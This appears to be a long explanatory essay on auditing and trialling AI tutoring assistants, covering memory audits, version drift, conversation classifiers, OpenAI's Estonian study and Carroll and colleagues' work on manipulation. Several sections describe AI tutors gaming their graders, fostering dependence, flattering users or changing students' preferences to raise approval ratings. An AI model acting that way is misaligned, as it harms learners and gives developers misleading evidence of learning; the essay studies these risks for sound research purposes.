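To audit an assistant's response to a student's history, researchers can create pairs of accounts. For a month, one account in each pair asks for answers and the other asks for explanations. Then both send the same new questions, and graders who don't know which account is which record how often the assistant gives the full answer at once. Half the pairs have the assistant's memory switched on. Here are some invented results:

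| Full answer given at once | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Account that used to ask for answers | 80% | 62% |
| Account that used to ask for explanations | 50% | 60% |

With memory on, the two histories lead to a 30-point gap. With memory off, there should be no gap, so the 2-point gap that remains is due either to chance or to the switch not fully working. The estimated effect of memory is 30 − 2 = 28 points. Replies to one account share the same history, so researchers need many accounts, not just many questions, just as a school trial needs many classes.

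A month of scripted messages may not look much like a real student. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had AI models run 1,120 accounts on X, reading each post and deciding whether to like it, ignore it, read the replies or follow its author. There were 14 personas, each with a written description of a person's background and politics. Every persona had 80 accounts with the same description, but some of them showed X a different age, gender or location. If π is the persona's way of behaving and *s* is what the platform can see, the quantity they estimate is:

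Δ = E[Y | *s*₁, π] − E[Y | *s*₀, π]

Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed. Because π is the same on both sides, Δ measures how X responds to, say, a stated age of 55 compared with 25. Audits with real users can't separate this response from the effect of users' behavior, because 55-year-olds also behave differently from 25-year-olds.

Age, gender and location made almost no difference when averaged over all personas. Within single personas, significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance. That suggests X responds to these details in ways that differ between personas, and that about half of the significant effects are false positives. With roughly 20 accounts in each condition, the typical gap between two conditions due to chance alone is √(2/20), or about 0.32 SD, so an audit of this size can't identify which effects are real.

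The same design would work for an assistant. Researchers could keep a student's questions and mistakes identical and vary only her stated age or whether she says she is bad at maths, to see if the assistant's replies become less demanding.

### Can researchers really switch memory off?

The paired design depends on a clean comparison between memory on and memory off. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested this for ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in about 3,800 conversations. They gave invented users personal details too unusual to guess, so an assistant that later produced one must have stored it. They then asked about the details with all memory on, with only saved facts on, and after deleting everything.

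The memory users could inspect contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. All five assistants still revealed some details after deletion. Jarin and colleagues studied privacy and used only two invented users, so they did not measure whether memory changes how an assistant teaches. But their results mean that researchers who need a comparison group should use new accounts, which are safer than wiped old ones.

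Researchers can also plant unusual details to check that memory is off. For example, they could tell the assistant from a test account that they call factorising "the ladder trick". If the assistant uses the phrase in a later conversation with memory supposedly off, the comparison is contaminated.

### When the assistant changes during the study

In the Facebook experiment with chronological feeds, the comparison group used Meta's normal algorithm, which Meta temporarily changed after the November 2020 election as an emergency measure to limit misinformation. The experiment's researchers did not report this problem. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 such changes and estimate that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views.

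Guess and colleagues reported 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If Meta's changes lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the difference without them would have been only 22%, since 0.59/0.76 = 0.78. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes affected only part of the experiment.

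Assistants change too, often without notice, which is called version drift. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Each time, he opened a new temporary chat and asked the chatbot to score 40 government actions from −5 to +5, along with 15 possible reforms.

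Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. A researcher who asks each question only once could mistake this ordinary randomness for drift. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the order of the questions each day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for four of the five set-ups.

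The larger changes came suddenly:

- Mistral's chatbot moved to a new system on 27 September. Its comments on the actions grew from 31 to 90 characters on average, and its confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5. The main visible sign was that a menu option had a new name.
- Claude Sonnet 5 normally said that its knowledge ended in January 2026, but on six days it said August. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less contested. The company may have been running a different model under the same name.
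- Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral judgements on five days in the week before its successor came out, then returned to normal. Its comments were no longer than usual and it gave the same knowledge date as always, so only the judgements revealed the change.

Vasilyev used a permutation test to check whether the Sonnet result was due to chance. Of the 475,020 ways to choose 6 days out of 29, fewer than 1 in 10,000 gave a gap in comment length as large as the real one. The test assumes that neighbouring days are no more alike than distant ones, which may not be true. But slow drift would not easily explain why, on one day in the middle of the unusual period, the chatbot again said January and its comments went back to their normal length.

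A year-long study of Ines's school should therefore keep its own record of the assistant:

- Every day, send a fixed set of questions at least twice from a fresh chat with memory off, in the same words and the same order.
- Save the full replies, the date, the model's displayed name, all settings and the company's release notes.
- Ask the assistant for its knowledge date, but don't rely on the answer.
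- Regrade a sample of old replies every month. If an AI model does the grading, an update to the grader could look like a change in the assistant.
- Keep some accounts whose history never grows. If their replies change, the assistant has changed. If only the replies to accounts in regular use change, the cause is probably their history.

If the assistant is updated during a study, researchers can still compare students who were randomly offered it with students who weren't, but the result averages over several versions. Updates are a bigger problem when researchers compare the same students before and after, because they could mistake the effect of a January update for a change in Ines.

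### From imitated students to real ones

An audit shows how a system treats simulated users, who have nothing to learn. The accounts that Morosini and colleagues ran followed fixed descriptions so that their behaviour could not change. This makes the comparison clean but leaves out the change in behaviour that a study of learning needs to measure. An AI model playing a weak student also already knows algebra. Chang and colleagues' tutor scored higher with simulated students but no higher with real ones.

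Copying real students is also harder than copying video viewers. A bot can watch the videos Ines watched, but it can't always reuse her messages to an assistant, because some of them respond to what the assistant said. If Ines asked "why did you divide by 3?", her question makes no sense when the assistant has solved the problem another way. Researchers could replay only the first message of each of her conversations, or have an AI model adapt the rest, but either way the account would be less like Ines.

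The audit is more useful alongside a trial with people. Suppose 2,000 students all get the same assistant, and a lottery decides which students have the assistant's memory turned on. Test accounts with memory on and with memory off send standard questions every week, a random sample of students donate their conversations, and all the students take tests without help. The donated conversations show whether real students get the kinds of replies that the test accounts got.

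The audit helps to interpret the test scores. If the assistant behaves the same with memory on and off, researchers can't tell from equal scores whether personalised teaching works, because nobody received any. If it gives far more full answers with memory on and scores are still equal, within a narrow margin of error, the extra full answers probably have little overall effect on learning.

If scores differ, the cause may still be unclear. Suppose memory raises the share of full answers by 28 points and lowers test scores by 0.06 SD. Memory may also help the assistant explain things in terms Ines already knows, which could raise her score and hide some of the harm from full answers. Dividing the two figures gives a loss of about 0.02 SD for each extra 10 points of full answers, which could therefore understate that harm. To measure the effect of full answers alone, researchers would have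 to randomise them directly, through the assistant's written instructions or a browser extension.

An audit can also find harm that a trial would miss. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated feedback, it learned to give dangerous advice to only 2% of users, too few to noticeably change a school's average. Researchers can create 200 test accounts that all resemble those users and compare the replies with those to 200 ordinary accounts. This works only if they imitate the right kind of user, and conversations donated by struggling students are a good source of ideas for which kinds to try.

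## Reading conversation logs for changes in study habits

The assistant's log of Ines's messages can show that she began asking for finished answers in November, while a test in June can show only that she has fallen behind. Over a year, the log might show her moving from "why does this work?" to "just solve it", pasting in her own attempts less often, and no longer asking "are you sure?" The log also records what the assistant wrote just before each change.

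Logs are most useful when the order of events matters. InternetUA's *ШІ може погіршити ваші результати на іспиті* (2026) reports a Finnish study of an exam in which students could use AI if they declared it. Of 891 students, 159 did. On a data-analysis question worth 6 points, students who used no AI averaged 4.6, those who lightly edited an AI's answer averaged 3.8, and those who wrote their own answer and then asked AI what was missing averaged 5.5. The exam didn't test what students could do alone, and better students may have been more likely to write first. The researchers also relied on students' own accounts of how they used AI, but a log would show whether the draft or the request came first.

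But a log misses everything outside the chat. Ines may try a problem on paper before she asks, check the reply against her textbook, or get answers from another chatbot. In *AI takes root in university curriculum* (2026), EPFL, a Swiss technical university, reports that 15% of the students it surveyed said they always check AI-generated content. A log could confirm this only for students who checked in the chat. In the Maryland trial, Liu and colleagues found a large fall in participation on the course website, which the assistant's logs would not have recorded.

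### Turning conversations into labels

Nobody can read a million conversations, so researchers use a classifier, a program that sorts them into categories. It is now usually a language model with written definitions and examples of each category. For Ines's school, the researchers might have it label:

- what the student asked for (an explanation, a hint, a check of her own work or a finished answer)
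- whether she showed an attempt first
- whether she questioned or tested the reply
- whether she objected when the assistant was wrong

The last label requires someone to find the assistant's mistakes. If a new version makes fewer of them, Ines will object less often even if she is as critical as ever.

To validate the classifier, at least two people label a random sample of conversations without seeing its labels or each other's. Simple agreement can be misleading. If 80% of requests are for finished answers, a program that labels every request "finished answer" will agree with the human raters 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

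κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The useless program scores 0. A classifier that agrees with the raters 90% of the time, and uses each label as often as they do, scores (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

Even a good classifier makes real changes look smaller. Suppose it recognises 90% of requests for finished answers but also applies that label to 20% of other requests. If the true share of such requests rises from 30% to 60%, the labelled share rises only from 41% to 62%:

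measured change = true change × (0.9 − 0.2)

This correction works only if the error rates stay constant. If students start typing "q4?" where they used to write full sentences, the classifier may label the same kind of request differently. The human raters should therefore check conversations from every month without knowing the dates, and the researchers should run one fixed version of the classifier on the whole year's logs.

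### The same student or a different crowd

Suppose a company reports that requests for finished answers rose from 30% of the total in October to 50% in March. Its users may have changed their habits, or it may have different users. In this invented example, every student makes the same number of requests and nobody changes at all:

| | October | March |
|---|---|---|
| Students who ask for finished answers 20% of the time | 800 | 400 |
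| Students who ask for finished answers 70% of the time | 200 | 600 |
| Finished answers as a share of all requests | 30% | 50% |

A monthly average can also hide a real change. If the students who have come to depend on finished answers drop the course, the average number of requests for such answers may fall even though everyone who stays is making more of them.

Following the same students avoids the first problem, but one student's record is noisy. If Ines makes 20 requests a month and 40% are for finished answers, chance alone will typically move that share by about 15 percentage points from one month to the next. School logs can contain even less data. In the Tennessee trial, the median student wrote to Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised. Researchers therefore need to compare each student with their own earlier record and average the changes across many students.

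The work itself also changes over a year. *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (2026) examined first-year software engineering students' conversations with AI and found that the same student did more of the thinking at some times than at others. Assessment deadlines had only a weak effect on this variation. It also argues that whether students should do more of the thinking depends on the phase of the work. A student who looks up a definition in week two and asks for a critique of her design in week ten may not have changed her habits. Comparing similar tasks reduces this problem, but researchers still need a randomly chosen comparison group to attribute a change to the assistant.

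### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The researchers behind *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues, classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine a user's judgement:

- Reality distortion: the assistant confirms a false belief or makes confident claims about things it can't know, such as what someone's partner is thinking.
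- Value judgement distortion: the user leaves it to the assistant to decide what is right or wrong.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages that the assistant has written.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each for these three risks, from none to severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make the risks worse: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. The ratings describe a potential for harm, because it is rarely possible to tell from a conversation whether the user's beliefs or actions changed.

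Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software development.

These rates are rough. To validate the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

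Fifty conversations are also too few to validate a rate this low. The 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated 0.5% of the 110,233 conversations as severe for reality distortion, almost half of those 1,140 would be mistakes. The rate could also be too low, because a separate test found that the screening step discarded about 12% of conversations with a moderate or severe rating. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

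The paper also provides little evidence about study habits. Technical help counts as harmless under its definitions, so a student who had Claude write all her code would normally be rated "none" for action distortion. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment either, unless it affects how accurately people see the world or how well they can act on their values.

### A rise with several explanations

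Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them for longer. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rate rose partly because people talked more about relationships, health and other high-risk subjects, but it also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise. If the models alone had caused it, the change should have appeared at once, but the rate climbed over several months.

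Better models could even have raised the share of rated conversations that are risky without changing the number of risky ones. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 500 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the risky share rises from 30 in 1,000 (3%) to 30 in 750 (4%).

Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow individual users over time because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. They could see that conversations with reality distortion tended to escalate, but not whether the same person came back the next day. If 30% of students' transcripts contain a request for a finished answer, then 30% of students may always ask for one, or all students may ask 30% of the time. A student's request could be her first this year or her tenth this week. Any regret she feels a month later will also be missing from the transcript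 unless she returns to the same conversation to express it. The researchers recommend analysing several sessions from each user.

### What users and a preference model approved of

For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to conversations in general. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that went against their values. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the classifier identified many of the users who had acted against their values by their expressions of regret.

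The ratings covered whole conversations, so they can't show whether users liked the risky parts. Someone may have enjoyed a long, warm conversation in spite of the flattery. To find out, researchers would have to show similar users different replies to the same message.

*Who's in Charge?* compared replies to test Claude's preference model. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations, kept the 360 most likely to lead a model to undermine the user, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. The preference model neither strongly favoured nor consistently rejected replies that undermined the user. The conversations were artificial and the AI model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test is only a rough guide to what training would do.

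### OpenAI's study-mode trial and Measurement Suite

OpenAI is trying to follow the same learners over months. Its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) explains that the idea grew out of a trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which uses written instructions to make the assistant guide students through a problem and check their understanding.

Over 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics in sessions of about 40 minutes. The control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The other two groups each used one version of study mode for the first subject and another for the second, in opposite orders. In microeconomics, students offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience their scores were slightly higher, but the difference could easily have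 been due to chance. Technical problems had also reduced their study time.

Like the 17% loss in the Turkish trial, the 15% is a relative change, so it could be large or small in SDs.

The trial measured the effect of having access to the assistant. OpenAI wanted to know whether an assistant that teaches improves learning, but no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so students might have gained as much from an assistant that simply answered their questions. The exams also can't show whether the gain lasted, which OpenAI gives as a reason for building something better.

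In March 2026 it announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it had developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE initiative. The suite has five parts:

- System instructions set how the assistant teaches. They are a way to change its behaviour, so they measure nothing themselves.
- Learning interaction classifiers find "learning moments" in conversations from which OpenAI has removed identifying details, and label features such as engagement and the correction of mistakes.
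- Learning quality graders score each moment on whether the student achieved her goal and whether the assistant taught well.
- Longitudinal learning graders track the same student's engagement, persistence and planning from one conversation to the next.
- Standardised tests and questionnaires from outside organisations measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory. Students take them in ChatGPT before, during and after a period of access.

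Schools can add exam scores, attendance and classroom observations. These matter because three of the five parts depend on the conversations alone. If Ines closes the app to work on a hard problem on paper, a grader with only her messages may classify this as giving up. The standardised tests avoid this problem but measure general abilities, which could stay the same while she falls behind in algebra.

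### Nearly 20,000 students in Estonia

OpenAI is testing the suite in Estonia, in a study that it says covers nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. The students are part of AI Leap, a national programme that gives upper secondary schools a version of ChatGPT that asks students questions before it helps them. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI that combines chat logs with standardised tests. The trial also tracks motivation, persistence and learning strategies.

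Far fewer than 20,000 students will have useful logs. The app became available in late January 2026, and 7,700 students had activated accounts by March. Just under half of them, less than a fifth of all students, used it each week. If only these weekly users benefited, by 0.2 SD, the average across all students would rise by less than 0.04 SD.

Use also differed between schools. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) reports that this difference was the biggest surprise in interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools. At some schools, people didn't know how to create an account. The students with long logs may therefore come mostly from schools that were already good at introducing new technology.

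Because the programme offered the app to every school, comparing users with non-users would reintroduce self-selection. For a fair comparison, researchers need to assign something else by lottery, such as different versions of the app or extra encouragement to use it.

The Estonian researchers have not yet reported whether the app improves learning. At the start of the new school year, OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* called research on AI and learning "early and mixed" and said that Tartu and Stanford were still helping to develop the measures. In November OpenAI published a report on its work with governments. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, notes that the report contains no measured learning outcomes, though it does include an average satisfaction rating of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 students who used the Estonian app. This rating is weak evidence of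 whether the app works, because students may dislike an app that makes them think and still learn more from it.

OpenAI has published one other large experiment since March. *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a trial with over 1,000 students, run by researchers at Bocconi University in Italy. Access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of students' work on a realistic assignment, but this result concerns performance rather than learning.

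### When the measure becomes the target

OpenAI also wants the suite to "create a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes". But once a developer has used a measure to improve its model, a higher score is no longer independent evidence that students are learning more.

Chance alone can raise a tutor's score. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a tutor, and each version's average grade varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 20 will typically score about 9 points above the average. If the team releases that version and reports its score, the tutor will seem to have improved a lot. The gain would disappear if the team graded the same version again on new conversations.

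New conversations won't reveal a flaw in the grader. If the grader gives credit whenever the tutor asks a student to explain her reasoning, training will make the tutor ask constantly, and the score will rise with every new group of students whether or not they understand more. Only a different kind of measure, such as an exam without AI, can reveal this.

Training on the longitudinal graders would carry a further risk, because it would reward the assistant for changes in the student over months. If a grader measured persistence by how long Ines kept working in the chat, the assistant could raise its score by keeping her there even when she would learn more alone. Williams and colleagues studied the same incentive with simulated users, but over a shorter period and with a goal that sounded less beneficial. OpenAI has not said that it will use these graders as training rewards. It could instead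 use them only to revise the assistant's written instructions, which would give the assistant less opportunity to exploit the graders' flaws.

Developers continually test the Estonian programme's app on 19 criteria for good tutoring and adjust it where it falls short, so a high score on those criteria mainly shows that the adjustments worked. To protect students' privacy, the programme doesn't allow the model to be trained on their conversations, but developers can still tune the app to score well on a measure by rewriting its instructions.

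Developers still have a good case for using learning measures in training. They have to train on something, and the usual alternative is users' approval, which was above average for the risky conversations with Claude. Even a flawed measure of learning may be closer to what students need. Exam results come months later, and developers can't tell from them which replies helped, while a grader can score every conversation in time to fix a problem. OpenAI accepts that no single target is right for every school and wants educators to guide the trade-offs.

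This argument supports training on some learning measures, provided that others are kept out of training. Outside researchers could run an unassisted exam and a retention test, keep the questions secret, and publish the results whatever they are. They would also need the developer's logs to find out how students who did well had used the assistant. If the developer uses the results to choose its next version, the test becomes part of the training process, and the researchers need new questions.

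According to Park, OpenAI's November report recommends that governments require independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse. Estonia has partly done this. The University of Tartu is running the trial, but its researchers also helped build the app. The foundation behind AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from the university's Centre for Ethics, which recommended judging the app by the goals of Estonian education. A national exam written by neither OpenAI nor the university would be a more independent test of whether the app meets those goals.

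## Telling teaching from influence that serves the training signal

An independent exam might show that an assistant has changed how Ines learns, but it can't show whether the assistant taught her or manipulated her, because both change people and either can raise a training signal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews definitions of manipulation and identifies four recurring elements: the system has an incentive to influence someone, it intends to do so, the person is unaware of the influence, and the influence does harm.

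### When the teacher earns a bonus

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that some useful systems, such as one that orders maths exercises to improve learning, have this incentive by design.

People can have the same incentive. Suppose Ines's school pays her teacher a bonus for good exam results. Most of what the teacher does to earn it, such as explaining fractions a second time, is what a good teacher would do anyway. The bonus causes trouble only where it conflicts with learning, for instance if the exam never includes proofs and the teacher stops teaching them. Researchers who want to know whether an assistant puts its training signal ahead of the student's learning should therefore look for cases where the two conflict.

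Intent is less useful for making this distinction. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an influence if it reasons or plans about how that influence will affect its objective, but they note that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent.

### Openness about aims and methods

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires the person to be unaware of it. If Ines knows that an assistant is trying to change her study habits, they would call this persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't.

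Hidden influence can be objectionable even when the result is good. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that people care about how their preferences change as well as which preferences they end up with. It cites the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because it keeps people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. Colburn's account rules out induced addiction but allows learning that people undertake themselves.

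But good teachers aren't always open about their reasons. If Ines is losing confidence, her teacher may give her an easier problem without explaining why, since the explanation would spoil the effect. Full openness may also be impossible for an assistant, because its developers often can't explain why it gave a hint at one point and an answer at another.

Researchers could test whether an influence depends on secrecy by telling a random half of the students what the developer trained the assistant to maximise and how it tends to behave. If the assistant changes only the uninformed students, its influence depended on secrecy. If it changes both groups equally, the informed students may have accepted the influence or been unable to resist it.

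### Reasons the learner can assess

Philosophers of education have long debated how teaching differs from indoctrination. Some distinguish the two by the teacher's aim, and others by the method or the content. Another common view is that the difference lies in the result, because indoctrinated students keep their beliefs whatever the evidence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a related test for influence in general. As Franklin and colleagues describe it, an attempt to change someone's behaviour is manipulative if it does not engage their capacity for reflective choice.

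By this standard, an assistant teaches Ines if it explains how researchers test vaccines, but not if it wins her over by flattery or by sounding certain. Researchers can tell the two apart with the methods that distinguish understanding from deference, such as checking whether students also adopt the assistant's mistakes.

The standard is too strict if every step has to meet it. Children learn their times tables before they can assess the reasons for them, and most study habits come from practice and encouragement. Smokers may learn nothing new from the graphic pictures of smoking damage that Carroll and colleagues mention, but the pictures don't seem clearly manipulative. A more workable standard is whether Ines could later examine a belief or habit and give it up if she found it mistaken.

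### Growing independence

Good tutors usually help less as a student improves, which education researchers call fading. This gives the student less reason to return to an assistant, so training on engagement is unlikely to favour fading.

Rewarding a tutor for its student's learning can also eliminate fading. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained tutors to improve the scores of a simulated student, a small language model from Meta. The tutor and student discussed one maths problem for up to 22 turns. The student then tried a variant of that problem and could see its own messages but not the tutor's. The reward was the rise in the student's success rate divided by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 40% to 55% would earn 15/60, or 0.25.

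During training, requests for justification rose from 9% to 22% of the largest tutor's teaching moves, but the tutor stopped asking the student to work independently. Macina and colleagues explain that independent work helps over several problems, while each training conversation covered only one. A developer could therefore train an assistant on a real measure of learning and still get one that never asks users to work on their own.

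Depending on a tool can be a reasonable choice. A student with dyslexia may rely on software that reads aloud, and an engineer may rely on a calculator. Schools therefore have to decide in advance which skills students should keep.

Ines's decision to rely on the assistant is better evidence of what she wants if she makes it while she can still do the algebra herself. Franklin and colleagues note that people tend to prefer activities they find easier. If Ines stops practising algebra, it will become harder, and she may prefer the assistant partly because she has lost the skill.

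### Endorsement before and after

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. For example, a social media company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its platform next month. This would let users set the standard, though they might choose less time than the company wants.

People can approve of an influence afterwards because it changed them, as Bob did after he became a conspiracy theorist. Relying only on what people wanted beforehand can rule out good teaching, because a student who hates mathematics in September might reject any plan to make her love it.

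Researchers could reduce both problems by asking at better times and giving people more information. In September, Ines could say how she hopes to be studying by June. In June, after two weeks without the assistant, she could see a record of how her habits and unassisted scores had changed and say whether she approves. If the change matches what she hoped for in September and she approves of it in June, that is good evidence that the influence was welcome. If she approves only in June, researchers could ask students who had not used the assistant whether they would want the same change.

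Franklin and colleagues call preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences, and say that a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Ines vaguely wishes she enjoyed studying on Saturdays but strongly prefers to see her friends, her wish doesn't entitle an assistant to keep her from them.

### Why ratings can't settle it

Scores from users cannot replace these judgements. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues give identical numbers to the cases of Bob and Diana, the tired woman with the AI personal trainer. They conclude that if a system could be used by either person and were given only the numbers, no single objective would make it leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. The system would need other information, such as whether it had misled the person.

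Nora Ammann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, calls this the problem of legitimate value change. People's values often change for good reasons, so a ban on changing them would prevent education as well as manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that avoids deciding which changes are legitimate. A policy, π, is acceptable only if every version of the user that the system could produce would score it at least as highly as doing nothing:

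EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every reachable cognitive state θ

EU_θ is the total score a user in state θ is expected to give. The system must choose an acceptable policy for which no other acceptable policy is better for one version of the user without being worse for another.

Here are invented total scores for Ines:

| Score given by | Do nothing | Give hints | Give full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
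| Ines as she is now | 0 | +4 | +6 |
| Ines if she became more independent | 0 | +8 | −3 |
| Ines if she became dependent | 0 | −2 | +9 |

Full answers are unacceptable because an independent Ines would score them below zero, and hints are unacceptable because a dependent Ines would do the same to them. The assistant must therefore do nothing, even though Ines wants help now and may never become dependent. If the dependent Ines scored hints at +1 instead, the assistant would have to give them. The rule protects Ines from full answers in both cases, but whether she gets any teaching depends on a small change in one hypothetical score.

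### Randomising the training signal

Researchers can measure whether the training signal changed students and in which direction, though they can't directly measure whether that influence was legitimate. The best way to measure the change is to randomly assign students to models that differ only in what the developer trained them to maximise. These models would have identical instructions, unlike GPT Base and GPT Tutor.

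Suppose a developer makes three versions of one tutor. It leaves the starting version as it is, trains a copy on students' thumbs-up clicks, and trains another copy for equally long on students' scores in unassisted tests a month after each lesson. A lottery then assigns 1,500 new students to each version, and nobody updates the models for six months. Here are invented results:

| Difference from the starting version after six months | Unassisted test | Replies given a thumbs-up | Requests for finished answers |
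|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on approval | −0.10 SD | +8 points | +12 points |
| Trained on delayed test scores | +0.05 SD | no change | −4 points |

If September scores predict 64% of the variation in the final test, the standard error of each difference in skill is about 0.02 SD. The loss of 0.10 SD is then very unlikely to be due to chance differences between students, but the gain of 0.05 SD could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to 0.09 SD.

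Training on approval raised approval, lowered skill and led students to ask for finished answers more often. We would expect this pattern if the assistant's influence served the training signal at the students' expense. Training on test scores also changed students, but in ways that most of them and their teachers would probably welcome. A company that looked only at approval would see no reason to release the version trained on test scores.

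Other results would mean different things:

- If training on approval had raised both approval and skill, approval would have been a reasonable training signal for these students.
- If approval had risen and skill had stayed the same, the assistant would have become more pleasant at no measurable cost to learning.
- If both kinds of training had lowered skill, the extra training itself might have made the model a worse teacher.

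### Better replies or changed students

The 8-point rise in approval could mean that the replies became more pleasing, that students' preferences changed, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers could have students rate both versions' replies to the same questions without knowing which version wrote each.

| Share of replies given a thumbs-up | Starting version's replies | Approval-trained version's replies |
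|---|---|---|
| Students who had used the starting version | 60% | 65% |
| Students who had used the approval-trained version | 57% | 68% |

Students who had never used the approval-trained version liked its replies 5 percentage points more than the starting version's, so the replies themselves account for 5 of the 8 points. The remaining 3 points, from 65% to 68%, come from a change in the students who had used it.

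This still doesn't show that the assistant behaves as it does because changing students raised its score. The change could be a side effect of replies that anyone would like. To test this, the developer could train one model on the click after each reply and another on all of a student's clicks over the following term. Only the second model would be rewarded for changing what students like later. If it changed students more, and this raised its total clicks, the developer would have good evidence that it learned to change students because doing so raised its score.

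### What could still go wrong

A trial with one model per training signal has the same weakness as a trial with one class per group. Repeated training runs with the same signal can produce different models by chance. Suppose the effect on skill varies across these models with an SD of 0.05. Two of them will then typically differ by about 0.07, however many students use them. The gap of 0.15 between the two trained versions would be only about twice that, and the gain of 0.05 could easily come from an unusually good run. Training four models per signal would halve the typical chance gap.

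The amount of training may also differ in practice. Clicks come after every reply, while test scores come a month later and depend on much besides the tutor. A model trained on test scores might therefore hardly change, and if users' approval of it also stayed the same, that would be weak evidence about whether they like good teaching.

Differences in accuracy could mislead researchers too. If the approval-trained model made more mistakes, students might learn less because of those mistakes rather than because the model gave them full answers. That would still be an effect of training, but it would need a different remedy. The final exam should also be one the developer kept out of training.

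Such a trial would deliberately give some students a version that may harm them. Many developers already train on approval, so the risk may be no greater than in ordinary use, but students and parents should know about it. The researchers could test students without the assistant every month and stop the trial if one group falls clearly behind.

### Human trials that come close

At least one experiment, run long before today's chatbots, trained computer tutors towards different learning goals and tested them on real students. *An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural language tutoring system* describes how researchers used records of earlier students to derive two sets of rules for choosing a tutor's next action. They derived one to favour decisions that contribute to learning and the other to favour those that contribute little or nothing.

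Chi's *Induction of Adaptive Pedagogical Tutorial Tactics* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 57 students to better or worse tutoring rules. Both groups solved the same problems in the same amount of time. The average learning gain was 0.41 with the better rules and 0.25 with the worse ones, a difference of 0.81 SD. Because the sample was small, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.3 SD.

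This is good evidence that what a tutor optimises can affect how much people learn. It doesn't show what happens when a developer trains on approval, because the other objective tested was the opposite of learning, which no company would choose. The tutor also chose from a limited set of actions and could not write freely as a chatbot does.

Meta's experiment with heart emojis, by contrast, varied how much weight training gave to user approval but didn't test learning. No published trial appears to have done both by assigning students to AI assistants trained on different signals and measuring their unassisted skill months later.

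Georgila, Core and colleagues (2019) trained a tutor for interpersonal skills on a reward that included both learning gains and learners' confidence. Its users reported significantly more confidence than users of another version of the system, but did not learn significantly more. The researchers suggest that confidence may have had more room to improve. The result illustrates a risk of mixed rewards, since a system can raise its total through whichever part is easiest to change.

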